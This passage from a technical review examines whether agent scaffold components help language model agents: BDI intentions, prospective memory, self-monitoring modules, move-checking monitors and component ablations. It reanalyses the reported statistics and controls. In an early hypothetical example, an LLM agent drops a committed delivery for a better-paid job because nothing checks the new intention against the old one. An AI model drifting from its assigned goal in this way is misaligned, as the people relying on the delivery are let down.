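On the way, the agent receives an offer of a better-paid job that would make the delivery late. The filter rejects the offer because it conflicts with an existing intention, so the agent never compares the two jobs. Then the bridge closes. The current plan fails, but the agent keeps its intention because it can still reach the clinic, and it adopts the ring-road plan. AgentSpeak doesn't guarantee this recovery, since the agent checks a plan's conditions only when it adopts the plan. The programmer has to add a rule that makes the agent take up the goal again after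 a failure.

Finally, the clinic cancels the order. A single-minded agent would keep driving because delivery is still possible, but an open-minded agent would turn back if the cancellation removed the delivery from its goals.

Suppose instead that the agent's prompt has fields for belief, desire and intention, which the model fills in again on every turn. When the bridge closes, the model will probably write that it intends to take the ring road. A capable model may handle all three events correctly, and could also handle one that no programmer foresaw, such as a ferry that starts running that morning. But if the model responds to the better-paid job by writing that it now intends to collect that parcel, the scaffold sends the van there. The earlier intention is only text further up the prompt, and no part of the program checks the new intention against it.

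Real commitment requires the scaffold to store the intention, block conflicting actions and allow changes only on specified grounds. Nowaczyk recommends this arrangement, with the model proposing plans and the surrounding program deciding when to adopt or drop them. The agent can still fail if the list of grounds is incomplete. For example, if the ring road takes six hours and the medicine spoils in two, an agent with no rule about spoilage will deliver useless medicine.

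### Comparisons with and without BDI

In the first comparison, Ichida and colleagues varied the number of plans in NatBDI's library. They used an easy task, finding a non-living thing and putting it in a container, and a hard one, melting a substance. With no plans, the agent relied entirely on its reinforcement learning policy. The table gives the average scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | No plans | About half the plans | All plans |
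|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Find a non-living thing | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Melt a substance | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

These gains are large, but the plans contained much of the solution. To write the plans, Ichida and colleagues drew on worked solutions supplied with ScienceWorld and used a search program to find nearly optimal routes between rooms. The experiment shows that good instructions help, but it can't separate their effect from that of the BDI cycle. A language model given the same instructions in its prompt would have been a fairer baseline.

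The melting task also shows the limits of a fixed plan library. In some of the task's nine variations, equipment such as the stove was broken, and the agent's fallback policy was too weak to supply the new plan it needed. Performance also depended on how well the language model matched beliefs to plans. With the same plans but a much smaller model, the melting score fell from 0.67 to 0.23.

The second comparison comes from SocaSim, where Ling and colleagues removed the BDI module. The cooperation rate fell by 71.6%, and general trust dropped from 3.47 to 1.39 on a five-point scale. But this module chooses each agent's action, and the paper doesn't specify what made the decisions in its absence. These drops may show only that agents need some way to decide. A better control would give the same model the same profile and history and ask for a decision without the belief, desire and intention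 labels.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a more careful ablation, though for a model that predicts other agents' goals rather than an acting agent. The ablation removes either the belief or the desire channel but keeps the same kind of input to the final step, so any change in the score reflects the missing channel rather than a redesigned model.

*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) keeps the BDI component and removes two other modules from a simulated society. Removing either module did modest damage, but removing both made the structure of relationships collapse. BDI alone was therefore not enough to sustain that structure, but the experiment doesn't measure what BDI contributed.

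### Keeping and dropping intentions

Prospective memory is psychologists' term for remembering to do something later. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Pro-Memory, a store of pending intentions. The paper cites research on human memory rather than Bratman, but its ablations are relevant here because Pro-Memory has explicit rules for keeping and dropping intentions.

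Pro-Memory stores each intention as a record with a goal, an optional condition for acting, a note on whether the task recurs, and links to the observations that support it. When something new happens, the model chooses whether to act, look for more information or wait. Pro-Memory deletes a one-off intention once the agent has acted on it, and deletes any intention that the user withdraws. In one case, a user asked for a call to an insurance desk at a set time and later cancelled it. Pro-Memory waited, dropped the intention when the user cancelled, and stayed silent at the original time. A-Mem, a memory system that retrieves related records, proposed the call too early and then again after the cancellation.

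The main test was PM-Bench, a simulation of seven days with 80 decision steps. Its Set-F1 score penalises both missed tasks and tasks done when they aren't due:

$$\text{Set-F1} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of due tasks the agent selected, $FP$ the number it selected when they weren't due, and $FN$ the number of due tasks it missed. The table gives scores out of 100 and includes Wu and colleagues' reminder system.

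| Version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No memory | 52.2 | 45.6 | 47.8 |
| Wu and colleagues' reminders | 72.7 | 64.8 | 69.1 |
| Pro-Memory | 76.0 | 73.2 | 70.1 |
| Pro-Memory, intentions dropped at each new event | 73.8 | 71.3 | – |
| Pro-Memory, no links to evidence | – | 64.8 | – |

Dropping pending intentions at each new event lowered the hit rate by only about 2 points. The reported hit rates imply 81 scheduled tasks, so the difference is roughly two tasks in a single simulated week, which could easily be chance. Persistence may also have mattered little because the acting model could probably still read the original request in its own context, where the limits on Pro-Memory's store didn't apply.

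Removing the links to evidence lowered the score on Haiku 4.5 by 8.45 points and more than doubled the false-alarm rate. As a matched control, the model received the same budget of recent observations in place of the linked ones. An intention was apparently much more useful when the model's input included why it existed and what had happened to it since. Keeping completed one-off intentions instead of deleting them also raised the false-alarm rate on both Claude models.

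Pro-Memory's lead over the reminder system is less certain. On the Claude models, Pro-Memory also used a second memory of lessons drawn from the evaluator's feedback after each simulated day. On GPT-4o, Bei and colleagues left this second memory off for PM-Bench, and the lead was only 1 point.

Commitment should help most against goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its original goal during a long task, but none of these experiments measures drift directly. PM-Bench tests whether an agent remembers separate errands, not whether it sticks to one goal under pressure. In another SocaSim experiment, 200 agents kept switching between adopting and rejecting a care platform throughout 25 rounds. An intention field evidently doesn't prevent reversals, but some may have been sensible responses to new experience, and the experiment had no version without BDI for comparison.

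### Beliefs and planning in Battleship

*How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (Jung and Son, 2026) separated belief tracking from planning in a version of Battleship. The agent had 40 shots to sink ships covering 14 squares of an 8-by-8 board. It could ask up to 15 questions, and the information it received was unreliable. Jung and Son added components one at a time and played 54 games with each version.

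The first version had only beliefs, held as 500 guesses about the ships' positions that it updated after each shot. It fired at the most likely square and asked no questions. The planner, added next, compared possible shots and questions by how much each would narrow down the ships' positions. The reflection component tracked prediction errors and could change tactics when confidence stayed low. These three components were ordinary code. Only the last version called a language model, a small Gemma model that could revise the tactics when confidence was low.

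| Version | Games won | Questions per game |
|---|---:|---:|
| Beliefs only | 50.0% | 0.0 |
| With planning | 74.1% | 11.9 |
| With reflection installed but switched off | 57.4% | 8.0 |
| With reflection switched on | 55.6% | 8.0 |
| With revision by a language model | 53.7% | 8.9 |

Planning added 24.1 points. The 95% intervals of the first two versions overlap slightly (37.1 to 62.9 and 61.1 to 83.9), although Jung and Son describe them as non-overlapping. The gain is still unlikely to be chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about 18 points. Its cause is less clear, because the planner also let the agent ask questions. Jung and Son argue that the gain came from choosing and timing the questions well, but they did not test an agent that asked as many questions at random.

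Reflection was switched off in the version that fell from 74.1% to 57.4%, so it did not cause the drop. Installing the reflection component also changed the rules for asking questions, and the agent asked about four fewer per game. Comparing reflection on with reflection off is fairer, and those results differ by a single game. Jung and Son point to boards where reflection helped or hurt a great deal and conclude that it needs better calibration. But the boards they plot come from lists of the largest gains and losses, so we should expect large differences.

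The language model intervened on 4.3% of turns, and the agent won one game fewer than with reflection alone. In an earlier run of 18 games, this version had won 61.1%, compared with 50.0% with revision off, so the apparent benefit disappeared with more games.

Every version of the scaffold tracked beliefs, so the experiment can't show what belief tracking adds. But Jung and Son also tested language models that chose every move without a belief tracker or planner. Llama-4-Scout won no games and GPT-5-nano won 29.6%, but GPT-5-mini won 77.8%, about the same as the best scaffold.

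## Do self-models, metacognitive monitors and global workspaces improve an agent?

A monitor helps an agent when the scaffold uses the monitor's output to block or change an action. The best evidence for this comes from checks on whether a move is legal, which have little to do with self-knowledge. There is no good evidence yet that a self-model helps a language model agent complete more tasks. The clearest experiments on self-models and global workspaces used small trained networks rather than language models.

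### Monitoring and control

Metacognition combines monitoring, such as estimating how likely an answer is to be right, with control, such as checking the answer, changing strategy or asking for help. A student monitors when she suspects she hasn't understood a chapter, and exercises control if she rereads it.

If a monitor's estimate never affects the agent's choice of action, deleting the monitor doesn't change what the agent does. The same is true of a memory store that the agent never reads.

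A simple scoring rule shows the value of letting an agent act on its monitor. The agent gains one point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and scores zero if it declines. If it is right with probability $p$ and always answers, it averages $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points. If a perfect monitor lets it decline whenever it would be wrong, it averages $p$. With $p = 0.8$, that is 0.6 points without the monitor and 0.8 with it. If the agent has the monitor but can't decline, it still averages 0.6.

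There are two qualifications. A person may read the estimate and step in, in which case the control lies outside the agent. And training a network to estimate its own reliability can change weights it also uses for other things, even if nothing uses the estimate. A scaffold can't have this second effect because it doesn't change the weights.

### Self-monitoring in a small trained agent

*Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (Xie, 2026) tested whether self-monitoring helps a small neural network (about 37,000 parameters) survive in a simulated world. The network moves around a ring that contains five pieces of food and two predators. It gains a point for eating and loses five when a predator catches it. Xie measured success as food eaten per death and trained each version 20 times from different random starting points.

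Three modules monitored the network's internal activity. The first estimated confidence and measured surprise, the gap between the activity it had predicted and the actual activity. The second, a self-model, predicted the network's internal state five steps ahead. The third estimated "felt" time, which should have made the network give more weight to immediate rewards when a lot was happening. In the original design, these modules were add-ons whose outputs went back into the network as extra inputs that it could use or ignore.

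| Version | Standard world, 10,000 steps | Changing world, 50,000 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| No self-monitoring | 0.74 | 1.03 |
| Add-on modules | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Structurally integrated modules | – | 1.08 |
| Larger network, no modules | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| Add-on modules trained on random targets | 0.85 | 0.98 |

In the standard world, the add-on modules made no measurable difference. The scores with and without them were within 0.01 of each other (0.75 and 0.74), but the margin of error on that gap is roughly 0.17, so the scores alone can't rule out a modest benefit or harm. The modules' outputs are stronger evidence that they had little effect. In a run that Xie examined in detail, confidence stayed near 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and surprise didn't change even when the agent died. Shifting the confidence value by 0.5 barely changed the probabilities of the agent's actions.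 Xie's explanation is that the outputs only repackaged information the network already had, so the network had nothing to gain in training from using them.

Xie then built a "structural integration" variant, in which the outputs feed directly into decisions and training. Training multiplies the bonus for trying varied actions by $1.5 - c$, where $c$ is the confidence, so a confidence of 0.2 raises the bonus by 30% and one of 0.9 cuts it by 40%. The network's global workspace broadcasts every ten steps, or sooner if surprise is high. The self-model's forecast goes into the part of the network that chooses actions. Xie tested this variant in a harder world, where predators alternated between fast and slow phases, observations were noisy and 30% of the food was poisonous but looked the same as the rest.

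The integrated version scored 0.18 higher than the add-on version, which just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). That difference doesn't show that properly connected self-monitoring is useful, because the integrated version scored only 0.05 higher than the network with no modules and 0.10 lower than a larger network with no modules. Chance could easily produce either of these two gaps. Training the add-on modules competes with learning to survive, so they may have done slight harm, and integration may only have removed that harm. Integration also doubled the input to the part of the network that chooses actions, which added about 1,000 parameters.

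Xie also connected one output at a time. The self-model's forecast did best, at 1.04, compared with 0.96 for confidence and 0.94 for surprise. Xie concludes that the forecast contributes most, but these gaps are about the size of the standard error. All versions kept the global workspace, so the experiment doesn't show whether the workspace helped.

### Removing a self-model and a workspace

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built agents with mechanisms taken from theories of consciousness and then disabled those mechanisms. The theories included Baars's workspace theory and higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious only if the mind represents itself as being in that state. Phua does not claim that the agents are conscious.

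In the first experiment, an agent in a small grid world saw one of two noisy cues and reported which it had seen, with a confidence between 0 and 1. Its self-model was a network that compressed the workspace, the running memory and the agent's next action into a summary.

Phua measured the quality of the confidence values with type-2 AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Type 1 refers to performance on the task, and type 2 to judgements about that performance. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

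$$\text{AUROC}_2 = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Suppose an agent gives three right answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. An agent that reports 0.54 every time ties on every pair and scores 0.5, which is chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so lowering all five by 0.2 would leave it at 0.83. A high AUROC therefore doesn't mean that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

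Phua's agents identified the cue correctly 88.5% of the time with the self-model, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92. When Phua replaced the self-model's summary with zeros, accuracy was still 88.2%, but the AUROC fell to exactly 0.50, which is chance level. Phua compares this to blindsight, a condition in which people with brain damage can respond to things they say they can't see.

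The wiring made this result almost inevitable. The part of the network that reported confidence could read only the self-model, while the part that chose actions read the workspace directly. Zeroing the self-model therefore removed the information used to estimate confidence, which settled at about 0.54. The steady accuracy doesn't show that self-models are useless for a task, since the actions didn't depend on this one. In a more informative comparison, the self-model's summary predicted correctness 5.1% better than a standard statistical compression of the same size, so it had learned something specific about errors. To show that the agent needed a self-model at all, Phua would have had to train a version whose confidence came straight from the workspace.

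The second experiment tested the workspace, a store with four slots. The agent had to remember two cues while moving around and then report both. It got both right in 99.5% of episodes with four slots, 28.1% with two and 0% with none. But Phua had routed the cues only through the workspace, so an agent without one never received them. The drop to zero shows that the agent needed the information, but not that a workspace delivers it better than ordinary memory would. Two slots could hold two cues, but the network had trained with four, so part of the drop with two may come from removing slots after training. The slots also fill in a fixed order, without the competition for entry that is central to Baars's theory.

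The workspace also made the agent fragile. When Phua added noise to the slots, accuracy fell from 100% to 75% once the noise reached about 4% of the signal's strength. Agents that also had a self-model stayed above 80% with noise at 50%. But they were just as robust with the self-model switched off, so the benefit probably came from something else in their design or training. In a smaller follow-up, two of five such agents were less robust, falling to 75% accuracy with noise at about 17%.

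### What carries over to language models

Both studies trained small networks from scratch together with their modules, whereas a scaffold leaves the language model's weights fixed. The effect sizes therefore don't carry over to scaffolds, and neither does Xie's account of how training led the network to ignore its modules. Deleting a workspace from a scaffold may also remove little information if the same facts appear elsewhere in the prompt.

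The need for an experimental control carries over to language model agents because it doesn't depend on the kind of network. Xie's tests also carry over. A developer can log whether a confidence score ever varies, then change it from 0.9 to 0.2 in the prompt and see whether the agent's next command changes. The control, which corresponds to Xie's larger network, is a plain agent that uses as many tokens or model calls as the scaffolded one.

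*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which leading language models predicted their own success better than chance, but did not get better at it as they became familiar with a task. Even when models had useful internal information about their likely success, they often didn't change their behaviour in response. In agent tasks, overconfidence led to poor decisions.

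The estimates can also be crude. In one study that Liu and colleagues review, more than 75% of the confidence scores that models gave on a 0–100 scale fell on just three values, and a 0–20 scale gave more informative scores. More reasoning doesn't reliably help. In another study, long chains of reasoning raised accuracy but made the models worse at judging their own answers, though it tested only digit-manipulation tasks. There has been some progress, as GPT-5 could describe how it had weighed the factors in a decision about as well as people can, which GPT-4o could not.

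Models are hard to compare on such measures because a type-2 AUROC partly reflects how good a model is at the task itself. Psychologists correct for this with a ratio, meta-$d'/d'$. $d'$ measures how well someone tells the possible answers apart, and meta-$d'$ measures, on the same scale, how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information behind the answers. Liu and colleagues cite a case in which the AUROC and this ratio ranked the same models in opposite orders.

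Some of the more promising results come from systems in which a separate program acts on the estimate. In one, a small classifier trained on a model's internal signals improved decisions about when to use a tool. In another, a monitor stopped the model when it detected signs that the model had reasoned enough, which shortened the reasoning by almost 35% with little loss of accuracy.

### A monitor that can block a move

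*Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) introduced the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) to address a similar gap between monitoring and control. Language models asked to plan a route often try to move between rooms that aren't connected, even though they can identify the same moves as invalid when asked about them separately. MAP therefore has a separate module that checks moves and can reject them.

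One of their tests was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They reworded it so that GPT-4 was unlikely to recognise it. Each module is a copy of GPT-4 with its own instructions and up to three examples. One module sets an intermediate goal and another, the actor, proposes moves. The monitor checks each move against the rules and explains any violation so that the actor can try again. A predictor then works out the position after each legal move, and an evaluator estimates how many more moves the goal would take. The planner uses these modules to look two moves ahead and picks the most promising option, and a final module decides when the goal has been reached. *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, a later version of the paper, links these functions to particular regions of the brain.

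With three disks, MAP solved nearly seven times as many problems as GPT-4 did when asked directly. It made no illegal moves, even with four disks, where the other methods solved almost no problems. MAP also beat tree-of-thought, another method that searches through possible plans, so search alone doesn't explain its lead. GPT-4 did better when told the strategy for choosing intermediate goals, but still not as well as MAP. Mondal and colleagues also removed the modules one at a time and report that each was important. On a route-planning task in which the rewards changed partway through, however, MAP only matched the methods that used worked examples.

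The absence of illegal moves is good evidence that a monitor helps when it can veto an action. A module that screened out impossible actions had a similar benefit in dos Santos and Oliveira's science agent. But MAP's monitor checks moves against the puzzle's rules and doesn't estimate the agent's own reliability. For the Tower of Hanoi, a few lines of ordinary code could do the same check. MAP also makes many model calls where direct prompting makes one, and it cost so much that the team ran the four-disk problems only once.

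### Mosaic-Agent and the effect of an outside signal

Mosaic-Agent plays Turtle Soup, a game in which the player hears a strange scenario and asks yes-or-no questions to uncover the story behind it. Zhou, Wu and colleagues collected 400 puzzles in Chinese, translated them into English and built the agent to test language models on them (*What to Ask Next?*, 2025). One module pieces together the story and lists open doubts. A "meta-cognition" module classifies the puzzle by genre, such as crime or supernatural, and selects a questioning strategy to match. A third module drafts three questions and picks the best.

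The meta-cognition module has an explicit rule for control. After each new classification with confidence $v$, the agent updates its running confidence $c$ and changes strategy only if the increase is large enough:

$$c_{\text{new}} = 0.7\,c_{\text{old}} + 0.3\,v, \qquad \text{switch if } c_{\text{new}} > c_{\text{old}} + 0.1$$

Under this rule, the agent can switch strategies only if $v$ exceeds $c_{\text{old}}$ by more than one third. From the starting value of 0.5, that takes a new classification with a confidence above 0.83. Since confidence can't exceed 1, an agent whose running confidence has passed two thirds can't switch until a low-confidence classification lowers it. This prevents the agent from jumping between strategies, but it could also keep the agent on a strategy it chose by mistake early on.

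Zhou and colleagues ran their ablations with DeepSeek-R1 on the puzzles that experts wrote for the benchmark. The scores combine the logic, details and conclusion of the agent's final account of the story.

| Version | Overall score |
|---|---:|
| Full agent | 57.14 |
| Without the module that builds up the story | 51.76 |
| Without meta-cognition | 51.07 |
| Without choosing among three questions | 49.80 |
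| Without the key-clue signal | 46.73 |
| Without any of the modules | 46.24 |

Removing meta-cognition lowered the score by about 6 points. The scores for details and the conclusion fell, while the score for logic rose slightly. This is weaker evidence for metacognition than it seems, because the module mostly classifies the puzzle rather than the agent's own thinking, although a run of questions without progress can trigger it. Human experts also helped to write the strategies, so an agent without the module loses their advice as well as the ability to adapt. Putting all the strategies in the prompt would have separated these two effects. The team ran each puzzle only once, and DeepSeek-R1 also graded the results.

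Removing a signal that comes from outside the agent caused the largest single loss. The program that answers the agent's questions has the solution, and it marks an answer when the question touches on a key clue. If the solution is that a man was too short to reach a button, the question "Was the man short?" gets a marked "yes". Zhou and colleagues conclude that the other modules are ineffective without this signal, because the full agent without the signal scored almost the same as the agent without any modules. That follows only if the agent without modules also lacked the signal. If it still had the signal, the table doesn't show what the modules add without it. Either way, the agent relied heavily on this outside feedback, much as Reflexion relied on tests to find its errors.

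### MMEA and the joint removal of self and object

Wang and Tong (2026), in *Beyond Large Language Models*, report a much larger effect for a component with "self" in its name. Their system, MMEA, uses a language model to predict what a person in a story will think and do. For each event, it generates possible interpretations that pair a "Self Fix", roughly how the person sees their own place in relation to others, with an "Object Fix", a settled view of how events and rules work. It then weights each pair $j$ by

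$$P_j = \frac{I_j D_j g_j}{\sum_k I_k D_k g_k}$$

where $I_j$ is the confidence in the self part, $D_j$ the confidence in the object part and $g_j$ how well the pair fits the event. Suppose a colleague walks past without a greeting, and MMEA considers two interpretations, one in which the person feels disliked and one in which they feel secure. If $I$ is 0.9 for the first and 0.3 for the second and the other values are equal, the first gets a weight of 75% and the second 25%.

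On a set of event sequences that Wang and Tong built themselves, MMEA predicted 95.0% of thoughts and actions correctly. Without the Self Fix and Object Fix, accuracy fell to 62.0%, the largest drop in their ablations. Because they removed both together, the 33-point drop could come from either one or their combination. They could have begun to separate the two effects by giving every interpretation the same value of $I$, which would make both interpretations in the example equally likely. Even a large drop in that test would not be evidence for a self-model in the agent, because the "self" belongs to the person in the story.

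## What happens when components are combined, and when the model gets stronger?

A scaffold with every component is often no better than one with a few well-chosen components, and with small models it can be worse. The main counterexample is a research agent that got worse whichever component its builders removed. Stronger models seem to gain less from scaffolding on tasks they already do well, but the choice of scaffold can still matter a lot on harder tasks.

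### All 32 combinations of five components

*More Is Not Always Better* tested every combination of planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component was a short block of text in the prompt. The tool block let the agent search, look up a keyword and submit an answer, while the other four were only instructions on how to think. The memory block, for example, was an instruction to track confirmed facts and missing information, and the scaffold had no memory store to search.

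The main experiment ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on 100 HotpotQA questions with at most four steps each. It measured F1, which gives partial credit to answers that share words with the correct one. The study ran all 32 combinations once, then repeated the most important ones ten times with different random seeds. The table shows some of the averages.

| Components | F1 |
|---|---:|
| Tools only | 0.233 |
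| Tools and memory | 0.227 |
| Tools and planning | 0.222 |
| Tools, structured reasoning and reflection | 0.220 |
| Tools and reflection | 0.193 |
| All five | 0.177 |

The agent with only tools beat the full agent in eight of the ten repetitions (p = 0.023). Six of the ten larger combinations scored significantly lower than tools alone, before correction for multiple tests. The study reports the gap between the tools-only agent and the full agent as a 32% degradation, but it divides the difference by the full agent's score. Relative to the tools-only score, the drop from 0.233 to 0.177 is 24%.

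On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best agent had tools, structured reasoning and reflection. It solved 43% of the problems, compared with 22% for tools alone and 24% for the full agent, which also had planning and memory. Structured reasoning and reflection, which had not helped on HotpotQA, therefore nearly doubled the score, while planning and memory together seem to have cancelled most of the gain.

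The GSM8K scores come from a single run, and picking the highest of 32 noisy scores exaggerates its lead. On HotpotQA, the tools-only agent scored 0.284 in the first run but averaged 0.233 over the ten repetitions. The study's most general finding, that some smaller combination matched or beat the full agent in every setting, is also weaker evidence because of chance. Even if all 32 combinations were equally good, the full agent would come first only about once in 32 tries.

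The Shapley values use all the combinations, so they don't depend on choosing the best one. On HotpotQA, the values were 0.177 for tools, 0.028 for structured reasoning, 0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. On GSM8K, they were 0.065 for reflection and −0.057 for planning. The value for tools is inflated because only the tool block included the command for submitting an answer.

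### Why would extra components hurt?

The study suggests that components crowd the model's context, so their instructions compete for its attention. In its account, the hard part of HotpotQA is finding information, and anything unrelated to searching distracts the small model. On GSM8K, advice that supports the calculation helps, but planning and memory dilute it. A larger model may have enough capacity to use several components at once. Each of these three explanations rests on one pairing of model and task, and the study doesn't claim to have confirmed any of them.

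To rule out prompt length as the cause of interference, one experiment replaced the real components with meaningless padding of the same length. F1 was 0.031 with padding the length of two components and 0.198 with the real ones. The study concludes that the interference comes from the components' content. But 0.031 is close to the average for agents without tools (0.043), so the padding apparently replaced the tool instructions as well. A better placebo would keep the tool instructions and replace only the other components with padding.

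The limit of 256 output tokens per step may also have contributed, because an agent told to write a plan, a list of facts, a four-part analysis and a self-assessment has less room left for its next command. The study didn't test this. On the 19 HotpotQA questions where the simple agent succeeded and the full agent failed, no single component caused all the failures.

The evidence that components interact in complicated ways is weaker than the evidence for the overall pattern. In the first HotpotQA run, structured reasoning lowered the tools-only score by 0.067 and reflection lowered it by 0.072, but adding both lowered it by only 0.013. That is an interaction of +0.126, but averaged over ten runs it was only +0.045. The study also argues against building a scaffold one component at a time, because on GSM8K such a search would supposedly stop at tools alone. Its own scores contradict that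 claim, since adding reflection raised accuracy from 22% to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raised it to 43%, the highest of all.

Tools alone also beat the full agent with all three prompt wordings, by 3% to 20%, but the ranking of the other combinations changed a great deal. The harm from extra components varied between models. The next table gives F1 on HotpotQA from single runs.

| Model | Tools only | Tools and reflection | All five |
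|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.233 | 0.229 | 0.218 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.284 | 0.212 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.369 | 0.441 | 0.372 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.396 | – | 0.398 |

With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, reflection helped, and the full agent did about as well as the agent with tools alone. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the most capable model in the study, the four extra components made no difference. The clear evidence of harm therefore comes from only one small, old model. Planning and memory are also of little use in tasks that take four steps, so the results are weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

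### Deliberation among four agents

Designers can also spread the components across several agents. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) gives four copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash different roles: one frames the problem, one explores options, one challenges them and one integrates the results. The agents exchange 14 labelled kinds of move, such as "propose" and "challenge", and write to a shared workspace. A closing procedure ensures that every session ends with a decision and a record of any dissent.

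A language model scored the results of 45 tasks from 1 to 10. The deliberating agents averaged 8.24, compared with 7.75 for four agents in an unstructured debate and 8.84 for a single agent. The deliberating agents used about 62 times as many tokens as the single agent. Prakash then removed one part at a time and ran each version on 25 tasks.

| Version | Tasks | Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full system | 45 | 8.24 |
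| Without roles | 25 | 8.61 |
| Without labelled moves | 25 | 8.32 |
| Without the closing procedure | 25 | 8.33 |

All three reduced versions scored slightly higher than the full system, but none of the differences was significant. Prakash ran out of budget for the fourth ablation, which would have removed the shared workspace, the part most like a global workspace.

These results give no sign that the roles, moves or procedure help, but they don't rule it out. Scores without labelled moves had a standard deviation of 1.47, so the margin of error on that average alone is about 0.6 points. Labelled moves could raise scores by half a point and the experiment could still give these results. To show that they add nothing useful, the experiment would need a margin of error small enough to exclude any benefit large enough to justify using them.

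The comparison is also uneven, because the full system's average includes five routine decisions on which it scored only 5.39. Its average on the other 40 tasks is about 8.6, the same as the version without roles and higher than the other two. The ablations apparently didn't cover all seven kinds of task. If the ablations left out the routine decisions, removing parts didn't improve the system. Comparing all versions on the same 25 tasks would have avoided this.

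Deliberation did beat the single agent on one kind of task, where the answer depends on combining information that no single viewpoint has. The difference (9.56 to 9.25) was significant but came from only five tasks.

### Adding components one at a time

Two other studies started with a simple agent and built it up. In *AEL* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), an agent managed a portfolio of ten shares and learned which of several memory retrieval methods worked best. From time to time, a reflection step diagnosed recent failures, added the diagnosis to the prompt and, if results remained poor, could write a new retrieval method. The study measured success by the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the volatility of returns.

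| Version | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---:|
| Basic agent | 1.35 |
| With tools | 1.29 |
| With tools and memory | 1.68 |
| With tools, memory and reflection (AEL) | 2.13 |
| AEL plus extraction of skills | 1.02 |
| AEL plus initial guesses about what works | 0.82 |
| AEL plus learned choice of tools | 0.43 |
| AEL plus an evolving planner | 0.41 |

Reflection's apparent gain over memory alone is large, but with only five runs per version it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). All the runs used the same 28 test episodes, so they don't show how the agent would perform in another market. The reflection step was also given data on sector returns and volatility that the deciding model wasn't, so some of the gain may come from that data rather than from reflection itself.

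A second test gives stronger support for reflection. On a stream of customer support tickets generated by a language model, reflection raised the share routed correctly from 71.1% to 84.0%. The standard deviation between runs was only 3 to 4 points.

The last four rows of the table suggest a different reason why extra components can lower the score. Components that learn need data, and the experiment had only 208 episodes. Splitting them among six planners, or among 120 pairings of tools and shares, leaves each with very little experience. However, Xu and colleagues switched these options off by default because they lowered the score, which partly explains why every change to the default made the agent worse.

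*CORPGEN* (Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) added components to UFO2, an agent that operates Windows programs. The agent ran on GPT-5.1 and was given 46 office tasks, many of them queued in the same session. UFO2 alone completed 4.3% of them. Adding a layer for hierarchical planning and summarising the context raised this to 8.7%. Adding tools for explicit planning, progress tracking and reflection did not change the rate. Adding a store of successful past runs, which the agent retrieves as examples, raised it to 15.2%.

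Those results correspond to two, four, four and seven completed tasks. The planning and reflection tools gained one Excel task and lost one Word task. Jaye and colleagues conclude that learning from experience helps most, but it added only three tasks. In another of their experiments, which seems to use the same arrangement of tasks, UFO2 alone completed five and the full system seven. The whole scaffold therefore added five tasks in one experiment and two in the other. The stored examples were added after all the other components, so they might have worked as well without the planning and reflection tools.

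### A system in which every removal hurt

*YouRA* is the best evidence on the other side. Its agent takes a topic, runs experiments and writes a complete machine learning paper. The agent has four components. A persistent record holds the hypotheses, test results and evidence. A separate controller determines when to continue, retry or start again. A reflection component turns failures into lessons that limit later attempts, and the fourth component gives the agent access to outside tools.

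Three models each ran the agent on ten topics, and four language models scored the papers from 1 to 10. Every removal significantly lowered the score across the 30 pairings of model and topic, by the amounts in the table.

| Component removed | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Persistent record | 1.32 | 1.12 | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| Controller | 1.82 | 1.20 | 0.35 | 1.12 |
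| Outside tools | 1.38 | 1.40 | 0.63 | 1.13 |
| Reflection | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

These losses sum to 4.25 points, but the full system averaged 4.57 on a scale that starts at 1, so it had only 3.57 points to lose. The components must therefore depend on one another. A comparison with two rival research agents also suggests this. The full system beat them by 0.85 and 0.64 points, but without the record or the controller it scored below both when running on Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5. This resembles the invented agent B, whose parts were useful only together. The ablation is a good reason to keep all four parts of this system, but a system designed from the start without one of them might do just as well.

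The controller ran on GPT-5.2, so removing it also removed a second model and its computation, which is another possible explanation for the result.

The contrast with the HotpotQA experiment probably comes from differences in task length and component type. An agent has far more chances to forget a failed attempt in a ten-stage research project than in a four-step question. YouRA's components also control what happens next. For example, a hypothesis can't advance until it has passed its required tests. The components in the HotpotQA study were paragraphs of advice that the model could follow badly or ignore.

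### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

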